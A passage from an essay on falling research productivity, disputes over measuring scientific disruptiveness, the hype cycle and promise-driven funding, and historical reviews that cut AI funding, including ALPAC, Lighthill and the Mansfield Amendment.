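| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
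| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | – |
| Heart disease survival | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | – |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The estimated fall in research productivity depends heavily on what counts as research effort. The estimates for chips include spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, with patents used to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. The fall was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on the assumptions. Counting only Intel would have given a 347-fold fall, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Cotton is an exception to the general decline, since its research productivity rose on one of the two measures.

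The medical results are less certain. They compare years of life saved per 100,000 people with the number of published papers or clinical trials. The years of life saved per published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006, but the decline almost disappears when the comparison uses all cancer papers instead of trials. Death rates also depend on factors such as how many people smoke, which have little to do with the number of trials.

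The company data are the weakest evidence. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" used growth in sales, stock-market value or employment as a sign of new ideas, and found that research productivity fell in most of the firms. But companies often grow more slowly as they get bigger and their markets fill up, whether or not their laboratories are running out of ideas. The study also left out decades in which a firm shrank. When it included such firms and treated their growth as 1%, research productivity still fell by about 10% a year.

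Falling research productivity is a poor guide to when to leave a field, and chips are an example. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest positive β in the table, so a given percentage increase in *A* made new ideas harder to find by an unusually small amount. Research productivity fell fast because *A* grew fast, and *A* grew fast because companies kept adding researchers to meet growing demand for better chips. A funder who had ranked fields by the decline in research productivity would have dropped chips before wheat.

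### Whether percentages are the right unit

*Should-Read*, an Equitable Growth blog post on the working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and his co-authors partly concede the point. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

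Chip research became more productive between 1971 and 2014 if progress is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip rather than by percentage growth. A 35% increase in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors as a 35% increase in 1971, and took 18 times the research effort. Each unit of effort therefore added more than 150,000 times as many transistors.

In the equation, the absolute gain each year is *g* times *A*, or αS^λ × A^(1−β). If effort stays constant, this gain grows over time when β is below 1 and shrinks when β is above 1. The objection holds for chips but not for most of the other cases. For the US economy and for corn, soybeans and wheat, β is well above 1, so the returns to research fell in absolute terms too. For corn, each unit of effort added between a seventh and a thirtieth as many bushels per acre in 2009 as in 1969.

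Even for chips, the best unit for measuring progress depends on how people use the transistors. Someone whose program faces a combinatorial explosion cares about percentage growth, because adding a fixed number of transistors each year would soon make almost no difference.

### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for a positive β is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones who worked with Bloom), has proposed another, which he calls the burden of knowledge. Each generation has to learn what earlier generations discovered before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer, or specialise and form teams with people who know the rest. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and a team requires paying several people to cover what one person once knew.

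History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers* reports Jones's finding that the average age at which Nobel prizewinners did their winning work rose by 5.83 years over the twentieth century. The increase was 4.86 years for great technological achievements and 6.57 years for an ordinary inventor's first patent. Jones also collected the ages of 55,000 inventors and found that, across a wide range of technologies, they were becoming more specialised and working in larger teams.

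*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that innovators don't make up for starting later by staying productive until later, so they are productive for a shrinking part of their lives. But this loss seems too small to explain much of the decline that Bloom and his co-authors report, a 41-fold fall in research productivity in the US economy. Someone who would have done useful work from 25 to 55 loses a fifth of that time by starting six years later. Either specialisation and larger teams account for much more of the decline, or most of it has other causes.

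The trends in age and team size may have other explanations. Young scientists may start late because of how universities hire and fund them, and a particle accelerator needs a large team even if its members had little to learn. But Jones's account has in its favour that it predicts younger discoverers in new fields, where there is less to learn. Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac, for example, were both 23 when they did their first work on quantum mechanics in 1925, though two physicists can only illustrate the pattern.

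### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over the decades. They used a citation measure, the CD index, on about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. For any given paper, the index looks at later papers, usually from the next five years, and sorts them into those that cite it but none of its references (*F*), those that cite both (*B*) and those that cite only its references (*R*). The score is

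CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. The idea is that a paper that changes its field makes people stop citing the work before it. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older work, the score is 0.4.

A paper with no references has no *B* or *R*, so it scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found 972,161 papers with a score of 1, about 4% of the papers in the reanalysis, and 142,362 patents with the same score. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the charts of the distribution, but they still counted in the averages. The databases listed no references for most of these papers and patents. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of each against the original documents and found that 93 of the papers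 and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. These errors were more common in older records, so better record-keeping looked like declining disruptiveness. When everything with a score of 1 was left out, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

The critics submitted their comment in 2023, and *Nature* published it on 12 August 2026 with a reply from the original authors. The comment's new title says only that the errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Vincent Holst works, makes the stronger claim that almost the entire decline disappears. However, the critics don't claim that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

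*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), a version of the reply, raises a serious problem with the check of 100 papers. Those papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, while the 2023 study had used Web of Science. Web of Science contained 48 of the 100 and had recorded references for 45 of them. The reply also estimates that a fifth of the critics' SciSciNet sample isn't research. That fifth includes editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which wouldn't be expected to have references.

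They then repeated the analysis with the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for papers with no references. Disruptiveness still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They compare the decline for papers to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel prizewinner.

The remaining decline of 0.082 is roughly a fifth of what the 2023 study reported, where the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The comparison is loose because the model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. The remaining decline can still look large because most scores are close together. By the reply's figures, a rise of 0.082 would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. The critics therefore seem right that most of the reported decline in papers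 came from records without references, but the 2023 study still seems right that there was some decline. For patents, about half of the reported decline remains.

It is unclear whether the remaining decline reflects a change in science. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) are among those who attribute it to citation inflation. As the amount of work to cite grows, a later paper that cites a given paper is more likely to cite one of that paper's references as well, which lowers the given paper's disruption score even if nothing else has changed. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their corrected figures suggest that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes a reanalysis that filled in missing patent citations and found disruption increasing in several fields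 related to computing. Park and colleagues answer that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, including some that do not use citations.

As of late 2026, the dramatic fall in the original charts isn't sound evidence that science is running out of ideas. The evidence that research productivity is falling doesn't depend on this dispute, because the figures for chips, crops and the economy don't use citation scores.

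### New fields and the economy as a whole

Progress in a single field could slow without progress in general requiring more research effort. Steam power gave way to electricity, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Each field may have advanced quickly at first and then slowed, while the next began its own period of rapid progress.

Bloom and colleagues tested this with figures for the whole US economy, where the gains from new fields should show up. They measured output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and more equipment don't account for. Since the 1930s research effort had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had fallen by a little less than half, which together give the 41-fold decline in research productivity. At that rate, the United States has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth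 steady. Research productivity fell about as fast in the whole economy as in a typical single field, whereas it would have stayed roughly constant if new fields had fully made up for the old ones.

The national figures are cruder than those for chips or corn. The measure of research effort includes spending on music, books and films, and leaves out research abroad that Americans benefited from. Total factor productivity misses much of the value of the longer lives that medical research aims for. New fields can also take decades to affect the economy. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when computers were spreading through American business, but the rise did not last.

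Studies of single fields count against the suggestion by other economists that the national decline in research productivity may be an illusion. An economy with more products spreads its researchers over more of them, so total effort could rise while the effort per product, and the progress it brings, stayed constant. But the effort devoted to chips and to most of the crops studied rose steeply, while their growth rates did not.

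Chips and crops are old fields, though, and younger ones can behave differently. In cancer research, the years of life saved per trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. Park and colleagues cite studies in which disruptiveness increased in AI and fetal surgery, although the doubts about the index apply to these as well. A new programme may therefore have several years in which each advance takes less effort than the last, and a funder can't tell from its early results when that will end.

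What counts as a field also matters. Chip makers replaced much of their technology between 1971 and 2014, including the methods for printing circuits and, near the end, the shape of the transistor. An engineer who followed only one of these techniques would have seen it improve, level off and disappear. Moore's law continued because companies funded the next technique before the old one had stopped improving.

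## How promises raise money and then turn against a field

Moore's law was a promise as well as an observation. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps that listed what each kind of equipment had to achieve, and by when, for the doubling to continue. A firm that made lenses for chip factories worked to those dates because it expected its customers and competitors to do the same. The prediction held for so long partly because many firms acted on it.

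Sociologists call public statements about what a technology will do "expectations". *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), helped to establish the study of expectations as a field. Nerlich (2017) quotes a founding article that calls expectations "performative", meaning that describing a future can lead people to invest in it, which makes that future more likely. But the same statements can hurt a research field later, when someone compares them with the results.

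### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises turn into requirements. He and his colleague Arie Rip developed this idea into what sociologists now call the promise-requirement cycle.

Researchers start by saying that their line of work could solve some problem. According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, people are more likely to believe them if the problem is already a common worry, the researchers have a good record, and there is a reason to hurry, such as a foreign rival. Japan's Fifth Generation project gave American computer scientists such a rival. A sponsor who believes the promise pays for the work and then has to justify the spending to someone else. The researchers now have to do what they had only said they could do. They agree on specifications and deadlines with the sponsor, and unfunded alternatives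 fall behind. At each deadline, the sponsor compares the results with the promise. If the results are good, the researchers can make a bigger promise, but if they are poor, the researchers have to revise the promise or lose the money.

Van Lente and Rip saw the early part of the cycle in membrane technology, the use of thin filters to separate liquids and gases. At conferences, engineers wanted to know what Shell was planning and how far Japan's programmes had got. Each firm's interest gave the others a reason to invest, whether or not anyone had a problem that membranes could solve. One engineer told van Lente that the field must be worth taking seriously because someone from a university was writing its history.

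A failed promise can also hurt people who never made it. Joly's example is gene therapy, the treatment of disease by changing a patient's genes. Its failure to deliver led American drug regulators, among others, to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Joly points out that nobody can really test a promise as general as "biotechnology will transform medicine". People therefore tend to judge it by narrower promises they can test, such as that a particular therapy will work.

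Disappointment can come from changes outside a field as well as from missed milestones. Biomass gasification, which turns wood and crop waste into fuel gas, has gone through two cycles of hype and disappointment since the late 1970s. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) found that expectations mostly followed changes outside the field, and depended less on technical progress or earlier expectations. For an energy technology, such changes would include fuel prices and government policy. Support for a field can therefore fall even when its research is going well, and can return without any technical progress.

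Researchers can also use a failure to argue for more funding. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, notes that when a technology fails, its promoters blame a lack of money, too much regulation or a society that wasn't ready. Sometimes they are right. A programme that needed ten years of funding and got three may well have failed for lack of money, but a sponsor can rarely check this without funding the remaining seven years.

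### Herbert Simon's forecasts

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations within "much less than 25 years". He thought researchers would reproduce the brain's abilities to solve problems and handle information within ten years. He expected a larger share of workers to be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout is an elephant driver) and a smaller share to be scientists and executives. Haigh quotes these forecasts in Communications of the ACM.

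Simon's forecasts for 1970 and 1985 were both wrong, but the field had no crisis in either year, and its professional societies were growing quickly both times. A missed forecast seems to do little harm until someone has a reason to use it against the field.

In a 1973 report, James Lighthill complained that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Wilson, 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). According to Haigh, Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, so the broken promises may have been a convenient argument for the cuts rather than their cause. Still, AI researchers had made that argument easy to make. Haigh cites the historian Jon Agar, who found that they had blurred categories in a way that let them present narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence. A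 critic who denied the connection could then dismiss much of the work.

In the United States, the step of the promise-requirement cycle in which promises become requirements was largely missing. ARPA supported its favoured laboratories without competitive review and without asking for specific results, so Simon's forecasts never became contract milestones. They illustrate the embarrassment a very large promise can cause, but not how a sponsor enforces one.

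### Who doubts a technology

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that trust in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, had developed the idea in a 1990 book on how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate. He drew a curve of how uncertain people are about a technology, from those who produce the knowledge about it to those furthest away.

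The engineers who build and test the technology are fairly uncertain, because they know how many judgements went into each result. Outsiders who distrust the organisation or back a rival technology are the most uncertain. Uncertainty is lowest in the "trough" between these two groups, among people who are committed to the technology but know it mainly from other people's reports, such as managers and users.

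The AI boom of the 1980s fits this quite well. At the 1984 panel, academics worried about the field's prospects while companies with almost no experience with AI had high hopes. If MacKenzie is right, the people who control a programme's money are often more confident than the people doing the work, so an ordinary setback is more likely to shock them.

Simon is an exception, because he had helped to write some of the first AI programs yet was far more certain than most people who had only read about them. Builders can be overconfident too, especially when their careers depend on the technology. They may also say more in public than they believe. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. They said that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver, but many also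 admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a sponsor who hears only researchers' public statements will underestimate their doubts.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, see a permanent tension between innovators' need to inflate a field's promise and their need to step in when inflated promises start to damage reputations and investment. Innovators are usually aware of the risk, since anyone in the business can list technologies that were announced with enthusiasm and then came to nothing.

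### The hype cycle and its tests

Gartner, an American technology consultancy, introduced the best-known model of what happens next in 1995. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, summarise its five stages:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A new technology attracts interest before anyone knows what it is good for.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Early successes and press coverage lead to unrealistic predictions. Many projects start and most of them fail.
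3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Interest and investment fall.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Users work out where the technology is worth having.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** The technology becomes mainstream.

The curve combines two others, as the engineers Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer showed in a 2010 critique. One is a bell curve for hype, *H*(*t*), which rises quickly and falls back to nothing. The other is an S-curve for the maturity of the technology, *M*(*t*), which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The hype cycle is roughly their sum:

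*E*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) + *M*(*t*)

Once the hype has died away, *H* is close to zero and *E* is almost equal to *M*. The recovery on the right of the chart comes entirely from the assumption that the technology will mature. If it never does, *M* stays flat and the curve has no slope of enlightenment or plateau. An investor therefore can't use the curve to predict whether a technology will recover. Adding the two curves also makes little sense without a common unit for excitement and technical maturity. Gartner first labelled the vertical axis "visibility" and later "expectations", and its analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement instead of plotting measurements.

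Steinert and Leifer found that many technologies did not move along the curve from one year's chart to the next, and a 2016 review by Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert found the same using Gartner's own records. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's main charts since 2000 for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, recognisably went through the whole cycle. In August 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

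These counts also can't show whether a technology disappeared from a chart because it failed, because Gartner renamed it or because the analysts needed the space. But errors in the counts would have to be very large for the full cycle to be the normal path.

Measuring press coverage directly avoids relying on Gartner's choices. Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine did this in 2013 for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones. All three had been hyped, but their coverage rose and fell in very different ways. They concluded that disappointment does less damage to a technology if people still believe in the wider field. This is the reverse of Joly's example, in which one disappointing therapy damaged the reputation of a whole field.

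Some technologies have also had more than one peak. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen give the example of software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that firms that didn't invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. By late 2024 Microsoft's chief executive was predicting that agents would replace most business software. Calling this a second cycle would make it fit the model, but if a new cycle can begin at any time, the model doesn't predict much.

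A field can lose press attention without losing most of its money or people. In *What Happens after a Hype?* (2010), Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard studied stationary fuel cells, which produce heat and power for buildings. Press attention and expectations fell sharply after a peak around 2001, but research and development by the companies involved declined much less. Ruef and Markard argue that this was because people still believed in the broader goals, such as cleaner and more decentralised energy, and because programmes and organisations created during the earlier enthusiasm kept going. A field could also lose funding while keeping press attention, because a small group of sponsors can leave without the press noticing.

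Galanos similarly found that, in the history of AI, hype moved from one social group to another instead of simply fading. Disappointed engineers may give up a term just when civil servants or investors discover it.

Charts of AI's summers and winters deserve the same caution. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen combined 16 published charts of AI's history, rescaling each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest −10. The combined chart shows a long winter from 1995 to 2010. But the rescaling gives a mild slump and a total collapse the same depth if each is the lowest point in its chart, and many of the people who drew the charts had probably seen earlier ones. The combined chart measures how people remember the field, not how much funding it had or how much research it did.

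Joly objects to the hype cycle on moral as well as empirical grounds. If disillusionment is a natural stage, nobody is responsible for having promised too much, and there is little to learn from the promises that failed. He mentions patients with incurable diseases, for whom an inflated promise does harm that the technology's later success doesn't undo. Sponsors who trust the model may also wait for a recovery that, on *The Economist*'s estimate, usually doesn't come. Gartner's 2025 chart for AI showed generative AI entering the trough of disillusionment, but the investment boom was still running a year later.

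### Why successes may not count

Disappointments have done more harm to AI because the field often hasn't received full credit for its successes. The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which people stop regarding a problem as a test of intelligence once a machine has solved it. Others call this the "AI effect", and a popular version, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute-force calculation. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central problems of AI, but came to be seen as ordinary engineering.

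Simon and others had promised machines with general abilities, and Deep Blue could only play chess, so its critics could fairly leave it out of the evidence for general intelligence. But a funder asking whether AI research produces anything useful should count it, along with the speech recognisers and text readers. The AI effect harms the field when people confuse these two questions, because they then judge it mostly by what it has failed to do.

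Classification can have the same result without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. The Semantic Web, announced in 2001, was a plan to label web pages so that programs could reason about their contents. It came directly out of symbolic AI, and its founders made intelligent agents central to the plan. Yet the ACM's standard classification of computing files it under information systems, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found that it appears in none of the 16 drawings. People therefore remember a winter between 2000 and 2010, when AI-like research was booming.

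James Hendler, one of the founders of the Semantic Web, argued in 2008 that AI researchers were partly responsible for the AI winter of the 1980s. In Wilson's summary, Hendler gives three causes. The American government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, but the effect took five to ten years to appear because projects that had already been approved continued. Researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics on which they had made less progress. Computers also became so cheap that the laboratories that had controlled access to them lost their position.

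The first part fits the dates poorly. Cuts made around 1974 should have hurt by 1984 at the latest, but that was when AAAI's membership was doubling in a year. Company money may have hidden the damage, but if so, it is hard to say how much there was. The claim about disowning is more convincing. Even during the boom, Roger Schank was complaining that researchers were leaving science to build products, so at least some academics already saw commercial systems as a distraction. But nobody has shown that more loyalty from researchers would have kept sponsors paying after their customers lost interest.

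The AI effect also depends on how valuable the label "AI" is. Companies avoided it in the 1990s, but in the 2020s they put it on products with little AI in them. Wilson advises language researchers to remind journalists of older successes such as spam filters, early search engines and searchable archives. He argues that these examples earn the field credit for finished work and show the public how long useful technology takes to mature.

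### The defence of promises

A field that promised less might get no money at all. Joly, who is mostly critical of the system, accepts that new technologies need protection from demands for quick returns. They start out worse than the established technologies they have to displace, and they compete with other proposals for public funds. Haigh makes a similar point about early AI, which had few commercial uses and needed expensive computers, so it depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Companies that raise money today to build machines with general intelligence are in a similar position, though they have far more to show.

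Exaggeration doesn't always end badly. Haigh notes that people in the same period also made overoptimistic forecasts about computer graphics, databases, scientific computing and communication by computer, and that the technology eventually surpassed those forecasts. People in these fields promised too much too soon, but researchers could achieve what was promised with methods they had or would soon have. In AI, the methods behind Simon's forecasts turned out to be the wrong ones.

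The economist Albert Hirschman went further in 1967, arguing that people often take on worthwhile projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find solutions they could not have foreseen. Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested this in 2016 on 2,062 projects, mostly roads, railways, dams and other construction. Unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in only 22% of them. This is strong evidence against Hirschman's claim for construction projects, but weaker evidence for research, where one success can make up for many failures.

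A better objection to the defence is that a researcher who inflates a proposal often gets the grant, while any later loss of trust affects everyone in the field. One careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field, as Wilson concedes, so appeals to honesty will tend to fail while sponsors reward the boldest proposal.

Sponsors can give researchers less reason to exaggerate by not setting milestones, as ARPA did in the 1960s. Its money helped to produce computer graphics, the research that led to the internet, and timesharing, which let many people use one computer at once. It also paid for a decade of symbolic AI research that fell far short of Simon's forecasts. Without milestones, a sponsor loses the easiest way of deciding when to stop.

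## How funders decide to stop

Funders have stopped supporting AI research after very different kinds of review. Three American agencies consulted a committee about machine translation, while a British research council asked a mathematician from outside the field to review AI as a whole. DARPA set numerical targets for speech understanding and didn't renew the programme even though one team met them. None of these decisions rested only on evidence about the research, and in some that evidence was a minor reason.

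### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation, which the three agencies had been funding for about ten years. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins (1996), two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

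ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two possible reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research. The research might be good science relevant to the agency's mission, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefits, so it compared machines with human translators, who were cheap and plentiful. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

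The committee also cited a 1965 study in which people read different English versions of the same Russian documents: human translations, unedited output from the Air Force's translation machine, and machine output corrected by a human editor. Readers of the machine versions did worse than readers of the human translations on every measure.

| Text | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
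| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics, unedited | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

ALPAC printed samples from four systems so that readers could judge for themselves. One system gave every possible meaning of a word, as in "earth/land/soil". Another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "sea piglets", as "maritime piglets".

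Editing machine translations improved the text but used up the savings. The Air Force's system took 109 days on average to deliver a document. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or 78 days for a 10,000-word paper. The contractors charged about $33 per 1,000 words, according to a cost appendix published by the National Academies, and editing alone made up 31% of the cost of machine translation. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee thought unedited output was much cheaper than human translation, but too poor to use.

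Whether unedited output saves money depends on how many people read it. Suppose a human translation costs *H*, an unedited machine translation costs *M*, and each reader of the machine version wastes time worth *d*. The human translation is then cheaper overall when the number of readers is more than

(*H* − *M*) ÷ *d*

ALPAC assumed that unedited machine translations took twice as long to read as human ones, and calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than about 20 readers. Even a translated journal that the committee thought had remarkably few readers had a circulation of 200. But by the same calculation, machine translation was cheaper for a document that only one or two intelligence analysts wanted, if they could accept understanding less of it.

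The committee did not recommend giving up on the science. Pierce proposed in a statement that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. The academy's science policy committee had asked him for the statement because it feared that the report on its own would end funding for that research too.

Hutchins makes several criticisms of the report. ALPAC compared the four systems unfavourably with a 1954 demonstration, but researchers had designed the demonstration around a small set of chosen sentences, and two of the four systems were still experimental. In a test of editing machine output, eight translators found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the main text quoted at length from a translator who disliked it. The committee also considered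 only the American government's need for Russian documents, and ignored commercial uses and other languages. Hutchins thinks federal spending on machine translation was probably $12 million to $13 million, rather than the often repeated $20 million.

According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about 20 years. Some projects had already lost their money. Georgetown University's project, which ALPAC criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. Others continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC's findings did more to cause a funding cut than those of any other review of AI research in this period. They were right that the translations were poor and that there was no quick remedy. But they addressed only a narrow question about cost, and the sponsors treated them as a judgement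 on the whole field.

### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, approached James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was an authority on fluid dynamics but had never worked on AI. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and according to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, Flowers wanted help deciding on them. Researchers at Edinburgh, Britain's largest AI centre, were also pressing for an expensive American computer. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting people in the field. He billed £491.40 for 39 days' work, according to Agar's *What is science for?* (2020).

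The council printed his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** Machines that do a particular job, such as reading printed text or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **B, bridge activity, or building robots.** Machines that imitate human abilities such as hand-eye coordination or common sense, without doing a useful job. Researchers justified them by what they could contribute to the other two categories.
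- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system.** Computer models that test theories in psychology and neurobiology.

James Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had achieved respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped, and that robot building had done much worse. Since he saw robot building as the only link between the other two, he doubted that AI was a coherent field. Engineers could judge the automation work and biologists the brain models, and neither group needed robot building.

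Some of his observations were sound. He noticed that programs worked well only when their authors had built in a great deal of knowledge about the problem, which AI researchers were coming to accept. But he also repeated a theory, which he called highly uncertain, that men build robots because they can't give birth. He wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but banks were using machines for it by 1996.

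His conclusion depended on the classification. In one of the replies, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland suggested that B should stand for "basic". If a method for searching or learning is useful in both automation and psychology, research on it is worth funding even if the robot that first uses it is useless. Lighthill himself acknowledged that work on automation and robots had produced programming languages that people used well outside AI.

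Two of the other replies basically agreed with Lighthill. One was by Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, and the other was by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the mind. Longuet-Higgins coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). Donald Michie, who led the robot work at Edinburgh, defended it and asked for better computers.

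Historians differ on how independent the report was. Haigh claims that its purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar makes the weaker claim that the council gave Lighthill "a preliminary steer", and puts more weight on a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. The council's influence and Lighthill's own principles are compatible explanations, since a council can influence a review by choosing a reviewer whose opinions it knows.

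According to Bushell, there were also quarrels at Edinburgh over administration and access to the computer, which became so bad that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill said his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university could reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

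Michie (1990) disagreed in *Lighthill 17 years on*. He pointed out that in June 1972 the research council had published a review by its own computing committee, which marked machine intelligence for more support. He also said that Flowers never put Lighthill's report to the full council. By his dates, Edinburgh's robot project, Freddy, was cancelled in February 1973, two months before the report became public. If so, the public debate over the report began too late to save the project.

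Michie had a strong motive to blame the procedure, but he gave dates that can be checked. Those dates and Agar's evidence suggest that Lighthill's findings gave the council a respectable reason for a cut that the cost of computers and the quarrels at Edinburgh had already made attractive. The cut affected much more than one robot. Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, according to Bushell, and Michie says that many trained researchers went abroad. The council did not plan another large AI effort until 1982, when officials called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Michie thought they chose this term to avoid the old name.

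### Rules about military research

In the United States, a change in the law affected AI without anyone examining AI research. In 1969, Congress barred the Defense Department, including ARPA, from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Communications of the ACM dates this restriction to 1973, but it was in Section 203 of the 1969 military procurement act. It is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader. He and his supporters thought the military had too much influence over universities, and wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic research.

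The strict rule covered only one year's money. In 1970 Congress replaced it with a weaker version, which required research to have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a "potential relationship" to a military function. Dating the law to 1973 therefore makes it look like a more immediate cause of the mid-1970s cuts than it was. The strict wording had already lapsed by 1972, when ARPA stopped funding Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

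Officials may well have stayed cautious after the wording changed, since Congress could always tighten it again. Congress had created the pressure to show military value, but DARPA's managers decided what counted as military value. George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, made researchers say what they were trying to do, who would care, how much it would cost and how anyone could check their progress. AI laboratories used to open-ended grants found this hard.

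### A speech programme that met its targets

A field can lose its funding even when it meets an agreed target, as happened with DARPA's speech-understanding programme. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell set out what a system should be able to do within five years. DARPA then spent about $15 million on competing teams. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, performed best in the final tests of 1976.

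| | Target | Harpy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | "many" | 5 |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | a few hundred million instructions | 28 million instructions |

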